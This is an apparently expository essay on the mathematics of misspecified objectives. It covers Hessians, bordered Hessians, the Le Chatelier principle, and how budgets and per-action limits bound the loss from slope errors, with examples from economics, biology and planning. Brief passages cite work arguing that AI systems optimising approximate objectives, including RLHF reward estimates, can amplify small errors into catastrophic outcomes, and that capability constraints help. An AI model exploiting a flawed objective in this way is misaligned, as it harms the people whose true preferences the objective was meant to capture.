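# How Constraints and Bounded Action Sets Limit the Damage from Errors in an Objective

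## How a small error in an objective becomes a large error in a decision

In optimisation, an objective is a rule that scores every possible decision. An optimiser (a person, a company or a computer program) looks for the decision with the highest score. A farmer deciding how much fertiliser to spread has an objective, and so does a developer training a language model, even if no one has written the objective down in full.

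The score is usually somewhat wrong, because people estimate prices and effects from limited data and leave out things that are hard to measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from the premise that human preferences are too complex to codify, so AI systems pursue objectives that only approximate what their designers want. Developers can also estimate an objective from people's choices between pairs of answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how optimisation can amplify the error in that estimate into a large loss.

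A slightly wrong objective often leads to only a slightly worse decision. Whether it does in a given case depends largely on the shape of the objective near its peak and on how far the optimiser is free to move. Both effects appear even in a quadratic model.

### The quadratic model

Take a single decision, x, such as the number of hours to spend on some activity. The true objective, f(x), is what the decision-maker really wants to maximise. Suppose that it is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards everywhere, like a hill with one top. The best decision, x\*, lies under the top. The slope at any point is the value that one more unit of x would add: positive before the top, zero at it and negative beyond. The curvature, h, is the rate at which the slope falls as x increases. In a quadratic objective the curvature is the same everywhere:

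f(x) = f(x\*) − ½h(x − x\*)²

The slope of this function is −h(x − x\*).

The slope of the stated objective differs from the true slope by a constant e. If e is 0.1, the stated objective overvalues each extra unit of x by 0.1. The optimiser stops when the stated slope reaches zero, where −h(x − x\*) + e = 0. This point is a distance e/h from the true peak. Substituting that distance into f gives the true value lost, ½h(e/h)² = e²/(2h).

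With several decisions, x and e become lists of numbers with one entry for each decision, and h becomes a square table of numbers, H, the Hessian. Its diagonal entries are the curvatures of the separate activities. Each of the other entries is the amount by which one more unit of one activity lowers the slope of another. (Textbooks usually give the Hessian the opposite sign, so that it is negative at a peak.) The same two steps now give:

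- shift in the decision = H⁻¹e
- true value lost = ½eᵀH⁻¹e

H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, and multiplying by it replaces the earlier division by h. The superscript T turns the column of errors into a row, so the product is a single number. The second line follows from the first because the loss from a shift d is ½dᵀHd, and substituting H⁻¹e for d cancels one H against one H⁻¹.

The stated score does not reveal this loss, because moving from the true peak to the stated one raises the stated score by ½eᵀH⁻¹e, exactly as much as it lowers true value. *Second Order Risk* (Shepard, 2009) describes the same effect in investment portfolios, with a displaced peak and a loss that depends on the Hessian, though its formula omits the factor of ½. It adds that in finance the portfolio the model ranks highest tends to look better than the best one attainable with perfect information.

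Economists know the formula from the study of taxes. A tax raises the price buyers pay for a good above what it costs to produce, which shifts the slope of the buyer's objective by the amount of the tax. For a single good, Econlib's *Deadweight loss from taxes is proportional to the square of the tax* (2025) derives the loss as the area of a triangle, half the tax times the drop in the quantity people buy. That drop is proportional to the tax, so the loss grows with the square of the tax. Harberger (1964), in *Taxation, Resource Allocation, and Welfare*, extended the result to any number of taxed goods. The loss is −½ΣΣSᵢⱼTᵢTⱼ, where Tᵢ is the tax on good i and Sᵢⱼ is the change in purchases of good i when the price of good j rises, counting only substitution between goods. The taxes correspond to e and −S to H⁻¹ (strictly, to its counterpart under a budget, which comes from a larger matrix,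 the bordered Hessian). Using this method, Harberger roughly estimated that the US personal income tax cost about $1 billion a year by distorting the choice between work and leisure.

In *Sensitivity Analysis of Cost Coefficient Estimates*, Van De Panne and Bosje (1962) worked out how errors in a paint factory's cost function affected its decisions on employment and output. When the objective is concave but not quadratic, the two results hold approximately for small errors. *POTs* (2018), a paper on countering the harms of optimisation systems, uses this kind of approximation to estimate what happens when a provider's model of social benefit is wrong.

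### Two activities, one of them nearly flat

Suppose two activities do not affect each other. The first has a curvature of 1 and the second a curvature of 0.01, and the stated objective overstates the slope of each by 0.1. This error shifts the chosen level of the first activity by 0.1/1 = 0.1 and that of the second by 0.1/0.01 = 10. The resulting losses are ½ × 0.1²/1 = 0.005 and ½ × 0.1²/0.01 = 0.5, for a total of 0.505. About 99% of the loss comes from the second activity, even though its level hardly seems to matter.

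Low curvature has two effects that pull in opposite directions. The table keeps the slope error at 0.1 and varies the curvature.

| Curvature | Cost of being one unit off | Shift caused by the error | True value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 100 | 5 |

Dividing the curvature by 100 makes the loss from any given displacement 100 times smaller, but it also makes the displacement 100 times longer. Because loss rises with the square of the distance, the longer displacement multiplies the loss by 10,000, so the net loss is 100 times larger. In a direction with no curvature, the stated objective is a straight slope with no peak, and the optimiser keeps moving until something stops it.

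This seems to contradict the familiar advice that a flat objective leaves room for mistakes. The agricultural economist David Pannell argued for that advice in *Flat-earth economics* (Pannell Discussions, 2006). In one part of Western Australia, the most profitable amount of lime to spread on acidic soil was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any amount between 1.8 and 4.3 tonnes earned at least 95% of the maximum margin. A farmer can therefore choose within that range on other grounds, such as risk or cash in hand, and lose very little.

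The advice is sound for errors in the decision, where the size of the mistake does not depend on the curvature. But an error in the objective leads to a larger mistake when the curvature is lower. A parabola through the upper end of Pannell's range has a curvature of about 3.9, measured in per cent of the maximum margin per tonne squared. If a farmer's figures overstated the return on each tonne by 5% of the maximum margin, the calculated best rate would be about 1.3 tonnes too high and the farmer would lose about 3% of that margin. With a tenth of the curvature, the same error would make the rate about 13 tonnes too high and the loss would be about 32%.

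The loss therefore depends largely on whether the errors shrink along with the curvature. If someone multiplies the whole objective by 1.1, the peak stays where it is, because the slope error there is zero. If the slope errors are random, average zero and have covariance C (a table of how large they typically are and how they vary together), the expected loss is ½Tr(H⁻¹C), where Tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) uses Tr(H⁻¹C) to estimate how much worse a neural network does on new data than on its training data, and interprets it as the mismatch between curvature and noise. If both slope errors in the two-activity example have a variance of 0.01, the expected loss is again 0.505. If each variance is instead 0.01 times the curvature, each activity contributes 0.005, so the flat one adds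 no more to the loss than the other.

Something close to that second case can arise when the same data determine both the curvature and the error, as in ordinary curve-fitting. It is less likely when the error comes from another source, such as an outdated price or an uncounted side effect, because such an error need not be smaller where the objective is flatter.

### Where flat directions come from

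An objective is ill-conditioned when its curvature is far larger in some directions than in others. The usual measure is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is 100 in the example above. Measuring an activity in kilograms instead of tonnes can change this ratio, because it changes the activity's curvature. It also changes the slope error, but the loss ½eᵀH⁻¹e stays the same.

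The most common source of flatness is probably near-substitutes. Suppose a factory buys almost the same material from two suppliers. The total matters a good deal, but how it is split hardly matters. Let each supplier's own curvature be 1 and the off-diagonal entry of H be 0.98. The flatness doesn't show up when either purchase is varied alone. The curvature is 1.98 in the direction of buying more from both, but only 0.02 in the direction of buying more from one and less from the other. If the stated objective overrates both suppliers by 0.1, each order rises by about 0.05 and the loss is about 0.005. If it overrates one by 0.1 and underrates the other by 0.1, the first order rises by 5, the second falls by 5, and the loss is 0.5, which is 99 times as large even though the errors are the same size.

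The objective will also be nearly flat in the direction of any activity that barely changes what it measures. Adding variables makes flatness more likely. All the old directions remain available, so a new variable can lower the smallest curvature but never raise it.

Some of the best evidence on how uneven curvature can be comes from biology. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes such as metabolism and circadian rhythm, each with from about ten to more than two hundred parameters. They measured how fast each model's behaviour changed as its parameters moved from their published values. In all but one model, the largest curvature was more than a million times the smallest. The curvatures were spread fairly evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, so there was no clear cutoff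 between directions that mattered and those that did not. The flat directions were mostly mixtures of many parameters, as with the two suppliers, so checking the parameters one at a time would not have found them.

Fitting these models' parameters to data is somewhat different from making a decision. One of the 17, a model of growth-factor signalling in cells, also shows that flatness can be harmless when the errors come from the fit itself. An earlier team had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points. The plausible range for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the model made usefully precise predictions.

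*The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix* traces the pattern to sums of similar functions. One example is a radioactive signal made up of many decays with different lifetimes. Very different sets of lifetimes can produce almost the same signal, and the curvature in the flattest direction is 10¹⁰ times smaller than in the steepest. Not every problem with many variables has such flat directions, so it is worth checking each objective. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) compares several models and finds one exception, a plane fitted to data points (a standard form of linear regression), where all the curvatures are roughly the same size.

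### Feasible sets and constraints

Some theorems seem to show that small errors do little harm. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) proves one for an agent that acts over many steps. If the stated utility never differs from the true utility by more than ε, a perfect optimiser of the stated utility loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one. For a single decision the limit is 2ε, because the stated objective can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε. In a LessWrong post, Langlois likewise concluded that optimising a slightly wrong reward function produces a policy that is only slightly worse, for a suitable definition of "slightly wrong".

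These results assume a limit, ε, on the error in value, whereas e in the quadratic model is an error in slope. A slope error of 0.1 makes the value of a move wrong by 0.1 after one unit, by 1 after ten units and by 10 after a hundred. A fixed ε can cover this error if something limits how far the optimiser can go, but not if it can go any distance. This is the basic reason why bounded actions can cap the loss.

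The feasible set, or action set, contains every decision the constraints allow. An equality constraint requires an exact relation, such as that the hours spent on two activities add up to 40. An inequality constraint sets a limit on one side, such as no more than 25 hours on the second activity. A constraint is binding if it holds with equality at the chosen decision and so affects it. Equality constraints always hold with equality, but inequality constraints may not. The textbook chapter *Theory of Constrained Optimization* calls the equality constraints and the binding inequalities together the "active set".

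Suppose the true best level of the flat activity is 20 hours, and the slope error raises the chosen level to 30. A limit of 40 hours would have no effect, but a limit of 25 hours would hold the chosen level at 25 and halve the error in the decision.

Marklund and colleagues argue that when a highly capable AI system pursues a fixed objective defined over outcomes, constraining its capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable results. For constraints in general, we need to know how much a constraint can limit the loss, and what the optimiser will choose when it can no longer reach the maximum of its stated objective.

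## A fixed budget: what the bordered Hessian shows

An equality constraint is the easiest kind to analyse because it binds whatever the error in the objective. A familiar example is a fixed total, such as a week's working hours or a department's annual spending. Suppose someone must divide exactly 40 hours between the two activities from the earlier example, which have curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and the true best level of each is 20 hours. This budget allows the best decision, so any loss comes from errors in the stated objective.

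If the stated objective overstates both slopes by 0.1 and there is no budget, the optimiser chooses 20.1 hours of the first activity and 30 of the second, and loses 0.505. The budget makes that choice impossible. To find what the optimiser chooses instead, we need the conditions for the best division of a fixed total.

### From the first-order conditions to the shift

At the best division, a little more time would add value at the same rate in both activities. Otherwise, moving time to the activity where it adds more value would raise the score. This common rate is the multiplier λ, or shadow price, which is the value of one more hour in the budget.

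Activities may use a resource at different rates, and there may be several resources. Write the constraints as Ax = b, where each row of A lists how much of one resource a unit of each activity uses, and b lists the amounts available. In the example, A is the single row (1, 1) and b is 40. The first-order conditions are:

- slope of the objective = Aᵀλ
- Ax = b

Let d be the shift in the decision that an error e causes, and μ the resulting change in the multipliers. The shift changes the true slope by −Hd, and the error adds e to it. Both the old and the new decision satisfy the conditions, so subtracting one set from the other leaves:

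- Hd + Aᵀμ = e
- Ad = 0

The table of numbers that multiplies d and μ is [[H, Aᵀ], [A, 0]], the bordered Hessian. For the two activities it is:

```
1      0      1
0      0.01   1
1      1      0
```

*Quadratic Programming*, a textbook chapter, calls it the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker matrix. The chapter proves that the two equations have exactly one solution if no constraint duplicates others and the curvature is positive in every direction the constraints leave free.

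The equation Ad = 0 means that the shift cannot change any of the totals. Let the columns of Z span the directions that satisfy it. In the example there is one such direction, (1, −1), which moves an hour from the second activity to the first. Every permitted shift then has the form Zu, where u lists how far to go in each free direction. Multiplying the first equation by Zᵀ eliminates the multipliers, because ZᵀAᵀ is zero, and the rest is ordinary algebra:

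- (ZᵀHZ)u = Zᵀe
- d = Z(ZᵀHZ)⁻¹Zᵀe

ZᵀHZ is called the reduced Hessian. *Newton methods for linear equality-constrained minimization* uses this term and notes that the reduced and bordered equations give the same step. In the example, the reduced Hessian is the single number 1.01, the sum of the two activities' curvatures, because moving an hour between them changes both.

The true value lost is ½dᵀHd, as it was without constraints, because the true slope at the constrained optimum is zero along every direction the budget allows, though it may be nonzero in other directions. Since Ad = 0, the loss also equals ½eᵀd, half the dot product of the error and the shift it causes.

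*Quadratic Programming* works through a case with three activities and two constraints, which leave one free direction, (−1, −1, 1). The curvature along it is 13. Errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ in the three slopes can change the decision only through the combination e₃ − e₁ − e₂. If the stated objective overstates the first slope by 1.3, the first two activities each rise by 0.1 and the third falls by 0.1.

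### The sign test

Many economics courses introduce the bordered Hessian through a test on the sign of its determinant. With two activities and one constraint, the determinant is minus the curvature along the budget line, or −1.01 in the example. A negative determinant means that the objective bends downwards along the line and the point is a peak. In textbooks that give the Hessian the opposite sign, a peak has a positive determinant. *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, an online tutorial, shows the matrix for this case.

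Larger problems need a series of determinants, one for each free direction. Gould (1985), in *On Practical Conditions for the Existence and Uniqueness of Solutions*, replaced them with a count of eigenvalues, which suits the way computers solve these equations. In the sign convention used here, the point is a strict peak exactly when the bordered Hessian has as many negative eigenvalues as there are constraints and no zero eigenvalues. Gould traces the determinant tests to Mann in 1943.

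The bordered Hessian test checks curvature only in the directions the budget leaves free. Suppose each extra hour of the second activity were worth more than the last, with a curvature of −0.5. The objective would have no peak without a budget, but along the budget line the curvature would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so there would be a peak.

The sign does not show how flat that peak is. With a fixed total, two unrelated activities, each with a curvature of 1, give a determinant of −2. The two nearly identical suppliers described earlier, whose curvature matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.98 elsewhere, give −0.04. Both pass the sign test, but errors of (0.1, −0.1) cause a loss of 0.01 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

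### Errors that change only the multiplier

Any error splits into a part along the free directions and a part perpendicular to them. The perpendicular part always has the form Aᵀν, for some list of numbers ν. Substituting it into the equations gives d = 0 and μ = ν, so the decision stays the same and only the multipliers change. *Large-Scale Optimization with Linear Equality Constraints Using Reduced Compact Representation* proves the equivalent fact that, in the inverse of the bordered matrix, the block that turns errors into shifts in the decision stays the same after projection onto the free directions.

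Errors of (0.1, 0.1) are of this kind. They make each hour look more valuable than it is by the same amount in both activities, so they give no reason to move an hour from one to the other. The optimiser still chooses 20 hours of each, and the loss falls from 0.505 to zero. If the second activity used two units of the budget per hour and the first used one, the harmless errors would be in the ratio 1 to 2, such as (0.1, 0.2).

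The error still affects the multiplier, however. An extra hour in the budget is truly worth nothing, but the stated objective values it at 0.1. Someone who used the multiplier to set the budget would keep adding hours until the total reached 50.1, and the loss would again be 0.505. A budget gives this protection only if its size doesn't depend on the same faulty objective.

The rest of the error can affect both the decision and the multiplier. Errors of (0.1, −0.1) lie entirely along the free direction. They move 0.2/1.01, or about 0.2 hours, from the second activity to the first, and the loss is ½ × 0.2²/1.01, or about 0.02. Without the budget, the loss would be 0.505. The budget reduces it because the flat activity can no longer change by ten hours unless the steep one changes by ten hours in the opposite direction.

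### How much of the loss a budget removes

When the objective is concave in every direction, *Quadratic Programming* gives a formula for the inverse of the bordered matrix. The block that converts errors into shifts is H⁻¹ minus a second matrix that is never negative, in the sense that multiplying it by any error on both sides gives zero or more. The unconstrained loss is ½eᵀH⁻¹e, so the selection loss under a budget can never be larger. With one constraint, the reduction is:

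½(AH⁻¹e)² / (AH⁻¹Aᵀ)

In the numerator of this fraction, H⁻¹e is the shift the error would cause without a budget, and AH⁻¹e is how much that shift would change the total. A budget therefore helps to the extent that the error would have led the optimiser to overspend or underspend. Most of the mistake was a change in the total both for errors of (0.1, 0.1), which would have raised it by 10.1 hours, and for errors of (0.1, −0.1), which would have lowered it by 9.9.

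This comparison measures the selection loss from the best decision within the budget and the unconstrained loss from the best decision overall. A badly chosen budget adds an exclusion cost. If the budget were 30 hours, the true best division would be about 19.9 and 10.1 hours, and the ten missing hours would cause a loss of 0.495 even with a perfect objective. Errors of (0.1, −0.1) would bring the total loss to about 0.515, slightly more than the 0.505 that the same errors cause with no budget.

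### What to fix

The result also depends on which quantity the constraint fixes. The table assumes that each constraint fixes its quantity at the true best value.

| Quantity fixed | Loss from errors (0.1, 0.1) | Loss from errors (0.1, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Total hours | 0 | 0.020 |
| Hours of the steep activity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hours of the flat activity | 0.005 | 0.005 |

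Fixing the hours spent on the steep activity does almost nothing to limit the damage, even though each hour of error there does the most harm, because the activity's curvature already kept those hours from changing much. The hours spent on the flat activity can still change by ten.

Fixing the flat activity removes almost all of the loss, and the level need not be accurate. Setting it at 15 hours instead of 20 loses ½ × 0.01 × 5² = 0.125 by excluding the best level, which is a quarter of the 0.5 loss that the constraint prevents. Any level within ten hours of the best one is better than leaving the choice to the optimiser. The advice that mistakes matter little when the objective is flat applies here because the mistake is in the decision.

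### Why one budget cannot remove many flat directions

Adding a third activity as flat as the second makes the curvatures 1, 0.01 and 0.01. If the errors are (0, 0.1, −0.1) and there is no budget, the second activity rises by ten hours and the third falls by ten, for a loss of 1. The total has not changed, so a budget that fixes the total leaves the loss at 1. With errors of (0, 0.1, 0.1), the same budget would cut the loss from 1 to about 0.005.

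The two-supplier example shows the same difficulty with only two activities. When the purchasing department fixes the total order, it fixes the steep direction. This prevents the small loss from overrating both suppliers, but not the much larger loss from overrating one and underrating the other.

These cases reflect a general limit on how many flat directions constraints can remove. For any H, we can find perpendicular directions, one for each variable, along which the objective behaves like a set of separate activities. The curvatures along them are the eigenvalues of H. Suppose that m of these curvatures are at most some small number. Any direction that combines only those m directions also has curvature at most that number, because its curvature is a weighted average of theirs. These combinations form an m-dimensional space. Each equality constraint can remove at most one dimension from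 it, so k constraints leave at least m − k independent flat directions.

The full result is called eigenvalue interlacing. List the original curvatures in increasing order as h₁, h₂ and so on, and do the same for the curvatures r₁, r₂, … that remain under k constraints. (The columns of Z must be perpendicular and of length 1, or the units of measurement change.) Then:

hᵢ ≤ rᵢ ≤ hᵢ₊ₖ

The left-hand inequality means that constraints cannot create new flatness, since every direction that remains was available before. *Quadratic Programming* notes that, with such a Z, the reduced Hessian is at least as well-conditioned as the original. The right-hand inequality limits what constraints can do. In the three-activity case, h₁ and h₂ are both 0.01, so with one constraint r₁ must be exactly 0.01, whatever the weights in the budget.

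A different constraint, such as one fixing the difference between the second and third activities, could still have blocked the errors (0, 0.1, −0.1). It would have left the optimiser free to raise or lower both activities together. To choose between the two constraints, we would need to know something about the likely errors.

If the errors are random, we can compare the average losses. In the next table, one activity has a curvature of 1, a varying number of others have a curvature of 0.01, and the errors are independent with mean zero and variance 0.01.

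| Flat activities | Expected loss without a budget | Expected loss with a fixed total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 1.005 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 5.005 | 4.505 |

A fixed total removes 98% of the expected loss when one activity is flat, but only about 10% when ten are. Real problems may be closer to the last row. In the biological models described earlier, the largest curvature is typically more than a million times the smallest. Raising the smallest curvature to a hundredth of the largest in a typical model would take at least two constraints for every three parameters.

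### The Le Chatelier principle

Since the loss is half the error times the shift, a constraint that lowers the loss also weakens the response in the direction of the error. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle, after the chemist who described in 1884 how a system in equilibrium reacts to a disturbance. Samuelson (1960), in *An Extension of the Lechatelier Principle*, called the physical version vague and restated it as a theorem about the matrices that arise in maximisation. The theorem applies to rationing, for example, which makes people's purchases less responsive to prices.

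In the example, an error of 0.1 in the flat activity's slope alone moves that activity by 10 hours without a budget and by about 0.1 hours with one. The principle covers only an activity's response to an error in its own slope. Other activities may respond more than they would without the budget. In this case, the error has no effect on the steep activity without the budget, but takes about 0.1 hours from that activity with it.

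The added constraint must also hold at the original optimum, so that both versions start from the same decision, and the error must not enter the constraint. If a wrong price appears in both the budget and the objective, for instance, the optimiser may choose a plan that costs more than the money available.

With a quadratic objective and linear constraints, the shift is proportional to the error, so the principle holds for errors of any size. Otherwise, Samuelson's theorem covers only small changes. *Lecture 6*, a set of university notes on how optimal choices respond to changing conditions, gives an example in which the principle fails for a large change. A firm can make 10 units of output with two units of labour, or with one unit of labour and one of capital, or it can shut down. Output sells for 1 per unit, capital costs 3 and labour costs 2, so the firm uses two units of labour and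 earns 6. If the wage then rises to 6 and the firm cannot acquire capital, it shuts down and cuts its labour from two units to zero. If it can acquire capital, it switches to one unit of each and cuts its labour only to one.

In the same example, suppose the true wage is still 2 but the firm mistakenly uses 6 in its objective. With capital available, it chooses the mixed method and earns 5, which is 1 less than the 6 it could have earned. With no capital, it shuts down and forgoes the whole 6. The constraint excludes nothing the firm would want at the true wage, but it makes the selection loss six times as large because it removes the mixed method, which would have done reasonably well at both wages.

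*The LeChatelier Principle* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1996) extends the result to large price changes and to many problems that are not concave. According to *Lecture 6*, the crucial condition is that the activities do not switch between being complements (more of one makes the other more valuable) and substitutes (more of one makes the other less valuable). Suppose labour and capital are complements and the wage rises. The firm hires less labour, which makes capital less useful. Once the firm can also reduce capital, it does. That makes labour less useful, so the firm cuts labour further. If labour and capital are substitutes, the firm buys more capital, which also reduces its need for labour. In both cases, adjusting capital adds to the initial cut in labour. In the counterexample, capital replaces one worker but is useful only alongside another, so it is partly a substitute and partly a complement.

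This reasoning can fail when there are three activities that are all substitutes for one another. Cutting the first makes the second and third more attractive, but increasing either of those makes the other less attractive.

Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2025), in *Comparative Statics with Adjustment Costs and the Le Chatelier Principle*, replaced the assumption that some activities are fixed with a cost of changing activities. Their version keeps a complementarity condition on the objective but places only a weak condition on the cost, which is that moving any one activity closer to its starting level must never raise the adjustment cost. Milgrom and Roberts's result is the special case in which some activities cost nothing to change and others cannot change at all.

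A fixed total does not meet this condition. If one activity has risen by an hour and the other has fallen by an hour, returning only the first to its starting level breaks the budget, which amounts to an infinite penalty. So these theorems do not guarantee a weaker response to a large error when the budget is shared and the objective is far from quadratic. *The Le Chatelier Principle can be 'Expected' to Hold Globally* (1996) finds, more generally, that the principle does not always hold for large changes but does hold in expectation, under weak conditions on the probabilities of the different changes.

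### When the objective or the constraints are not quadratic and linear

For small errors, the bordered Hessian still works in much more general problems. Fiacco (1976), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Nonlinear Programming Using Penalty Methods*, proved that the optimum and its multipliers change smoothly with a small change in the problem if four conditions hold:

- The objective and the constraints have continuous second derivatives.
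- The optimum passes the second-order test, so that it is a strict peak along the free directions.
- The slopes of the binding constraints are independent of one another.
- Every binding inequality has a multiplier above zero.

The decision and the multipliers change at the rate M⁻¹N. M contains the derivatives of the first-order conditions with respect to the decision and the multipliers, and N contains minus their derivatives with respect to the change in the problem. When the only change is a slope error and all the constraints are equalities, M⁻¹N gives the same shift as the bordered Hessian at the optimum. This shift is an approximation that becomes more accurate as the error shrinks.

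H now includes the curvature of each constraint, weighted by its multiplier. *Second Derivative Test for Constrained Extrema* (2006), a mathematics handout, therefore begins by explaining that the test needs second derivatives of the constraint as well as of the objective. A curved constraint can supply curvature that the objective lacks. Suppose an objective rises in a straight line by 1 per unit, and a constraint keeps the decision on a circle of radius 10. The objective has no curvature of its own, but along the circle it falls away from its highest point with a curvature of 1/10. A slope error of 0.1 along the circle moves the decision by about 1 and lowers the objective by about 0.05. On a straight budget line, the same error would move the decision without limit.

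Fiacco's fourth condition ensures that a small error leaves the same inequalities binding. It fails if the 40 hours are a ceiling instead of an exact total, because the true optimum uses exactly 40 hours and more hours would bring no benefit. Errors of (0.1, 0.1) still cause no loss, because they push the optimiser towards more than 40 hours and the ceiling prevents it. But errors of (0.1, −0.1) lead it to use only 30.1 hours, so the ceiling doesn't bind and the loss returns to 0.505. *Generalized Sensitivity Analysis of Nonlinear Programs* (Stechlinski, Khan and Barton, 2018) extends the classical results to problems in which the set of binding constraints changes.

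## Limits on every action: how much loss they allow

A fixed total lets the optimiser move in any direction that doesn't change the total, so when many directions are flat, most of the loss remains. Separate limits on each activity prevent it from moving indefinitely in any direction.

Suppose a planner sets the level of each of 1,000 public programmes anywhere from −1, the largest permitted cut, to 1, the largest permitted increase. The planner has only a rough estimate of what each programme is worth. This common kind of problem is known as the "small-data, large-scale" regime. *Linear quasi-shrinkage estimator for high-dimensional optimization with linear constraints* (2024) attributes it to a combination of very detailed decisions, changing conditions and imprecise estimates.

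### The cap on selection loss

Let x\* now be the best decision within the limits under the true objective f, and let x̂ be the one the planner chooses by maximising the stated objective. The selection loss, f(x\*) − f(x̂), is the true value lost because the planner picked the wrong point in the feasible set. Operations researchers use the same measure when they optimise with predicted costs. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, defined it as the excess cost of a decision based on an imprecise prediction.

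The stated objective equals the true one plus eᵀx, the sum of each slope error times the level of its programme. No allowed decision has a higher stated score than x̂, so:

f(x̂) + eᵀx̂ ≥ f(x\*) + eᵀx\*

Rearranging gives:

f(x\*) − f(x̂) ≤ eᵀ(x̂ − x\*)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most ‖e‖ times ‖x̂ − x\*‖, where ‖e‖ is the size of the error (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and ‖x̂ − x\*‖ is the distance between the two decisions. That distance can't exceed the diameter D, the largest distance between any two points in the feasible set, so the selection loss is at most ‖e‖D.

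If every entry of e is 0.01 in size, ‖e‖ is 0.01 × √1000, or about 0.32. The diameter is 2√1000, or about 63, so the cap on the loss, which is the product of the two, is 20. Adding up the loss programme by programme gives the same cap, since each of the 1,000 levels can be wrong by at most 2 and each unit of that adds at most 0.01 to the loss.

The proof does not assume a concave objective, so the cap holds even when the objective is completely flat or has several peaks. For linear objectives, *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) gives a version in which the average loss is at most 2B times the average size of the error, where B is the greatest distance of any allowed decision from zero. For the planner, 2B equals D.

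If the slope errors vary with the decision but no score is wrong by more than ε, the limit of 2ε described earlier applies instead.

Limits on the programmes don't limit e. If the planner overrates a single programme by 10 per unit, that programme can lose almost 20, as much as a thousand programmes with errors of 0.01 each. To calculate the cap, the planner needs some idea of how wrong the slopes could be.

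### Where the limit takes over from curvature

We can tighten the cap if the objective has some curvature. Suppose that the curvature is at least μ in every direction and that the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let d be the distance from x̂ to x\*. The stated objective cannot slope upwards from x̂ towards x\*, or the planner would have moved that way. Its curvature then makes it fall by at least ½μd² between the two points. Including this fall in the earlier inequality gives:

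selection loss ≤ eᵀ(x̂ − x\*) − ½μd² ≤ ‖e‖d − ½μd²

The last expression rises with d until d reaches ‖e‖/μ and then falls. The largest possible loss therefore depends on whether the set is wide enough to contain a move of that length:

- If ‖e‖/μ is at most D, the bound is ‖e‖²/(2μ).
- If ‖e‖/μ is more than D, the bound is ‖e‖D − ½μD².

In the first case, curvature stops the optimiser before the width of the set matters, so the bound is the same as it would be without limits. The limits affect the bound only when the curvature is below ‖e‖/D. For the planner, this threshold is 0.005, where both formulas give 10, half the cap for a completely flat objective.

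| Minimum curvature | Bound without limits | Bound with every level between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 18 |
| 0.0001 | 500 | 19.8 |
| 0 | None | 20 |

A bound based only on the minimum curvature can overstate the possible loss. Suppose 990 programmes have a curvature of 1, ten have a curvature of 0.0001, and the programmes do not affect one another. Using the minimum of 0.0001 for all of them, the table gives a bound of 19.8. Applying the formulas to each programme separately gives about 0.05 for the 990 curved programmes together and about 0.2 for the ten flat ones, a total of about 0.25. Without limits, the ten flat programmes could lose 5.

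The proof requires curvature everywhere, but a weaker condition gives a similar result. Liu and Yang (2016), in *Adaptive Accelerated Gradient Converging Methods under Hölderian Error Bound Condition*, describe "quadratic growth", which for a maximisation problem means that at a distance d from the best decision, the objective is at least ½μd² below its best value. With the first cap, this gives ½μd² ≤ ‖e‖d, so the chosen decision is at most 2‖e‖/μ from the best one. The loss is then at most 2‖e‖²/μ, four times the bound under full curvature, and still at most ‖e‖D.

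Growth conditions like this one have long been used to study how optima respond to changes in a problem. Daniel (1973), in *Stability of the solution of definite quadratic programs*, covers quadratic objectives, and Bonnans and Shapiro (2000), in *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis*, cover a wider range of problems. *Robust Solutions of Nonlinear Least Squares Problems via Min-max Optimization* (2024) takes its growth condition from these two works and uses it to bound the distance between an ordinary curve-fitting solution and the solutions that guard against errors in the data.

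### Why flat programmes end up at their limits

Suppose that the programmes are separable, meaning that the level of one has no effect on the value of another. Let gᵢ be the true slope of programme i at zero (the value of the first small increase) and λᵢ its curvature. The true objective is the sum of gᵢxᵢ − ½λᵢxᵢ² over all the programmes. The planner's choice for each programme is then:

x̂ᵢ = (gᵢ + eᵢ)/λᵢ, cut off at −1 and 1

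A programme reaches one of its limits whenever the absolute value of its stated slope, |gᵢ + eᵢ|, is at least as large as the curvature. As the curvature falls, more programmes reach a limit. With no curvature, every programme with a nonzero stated slope does, with an increase of 1 if the slope is positive and a cut of 1 if it is negative.

Take a programme with a true slope of 0.004 and an error of −0.01, so that the stated slope is −0.006.

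| Curvature | True best level | Chosen level | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 1 | −1 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.008 |

The loss rises tenfold from the first row to the second, just as it would without limits. In the third row, it would rise tenfold again without limits, to 0.05, but with them it rises only to 0.008. It stays at 0.008 no matter how much flatter the objective becomes.

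The level itself is less stable. In a flat programme, changing the stated slope from slightly above zero to slightly below it moves the level from one limit to the other. *Pointwise Lipschitz Continuous Graph Algorithms* (2024) addresses the same problem in networks, where a small change in the weights on the links can change the solution drastically. It adds a curved term to the objective, which makes the solution change gradually.

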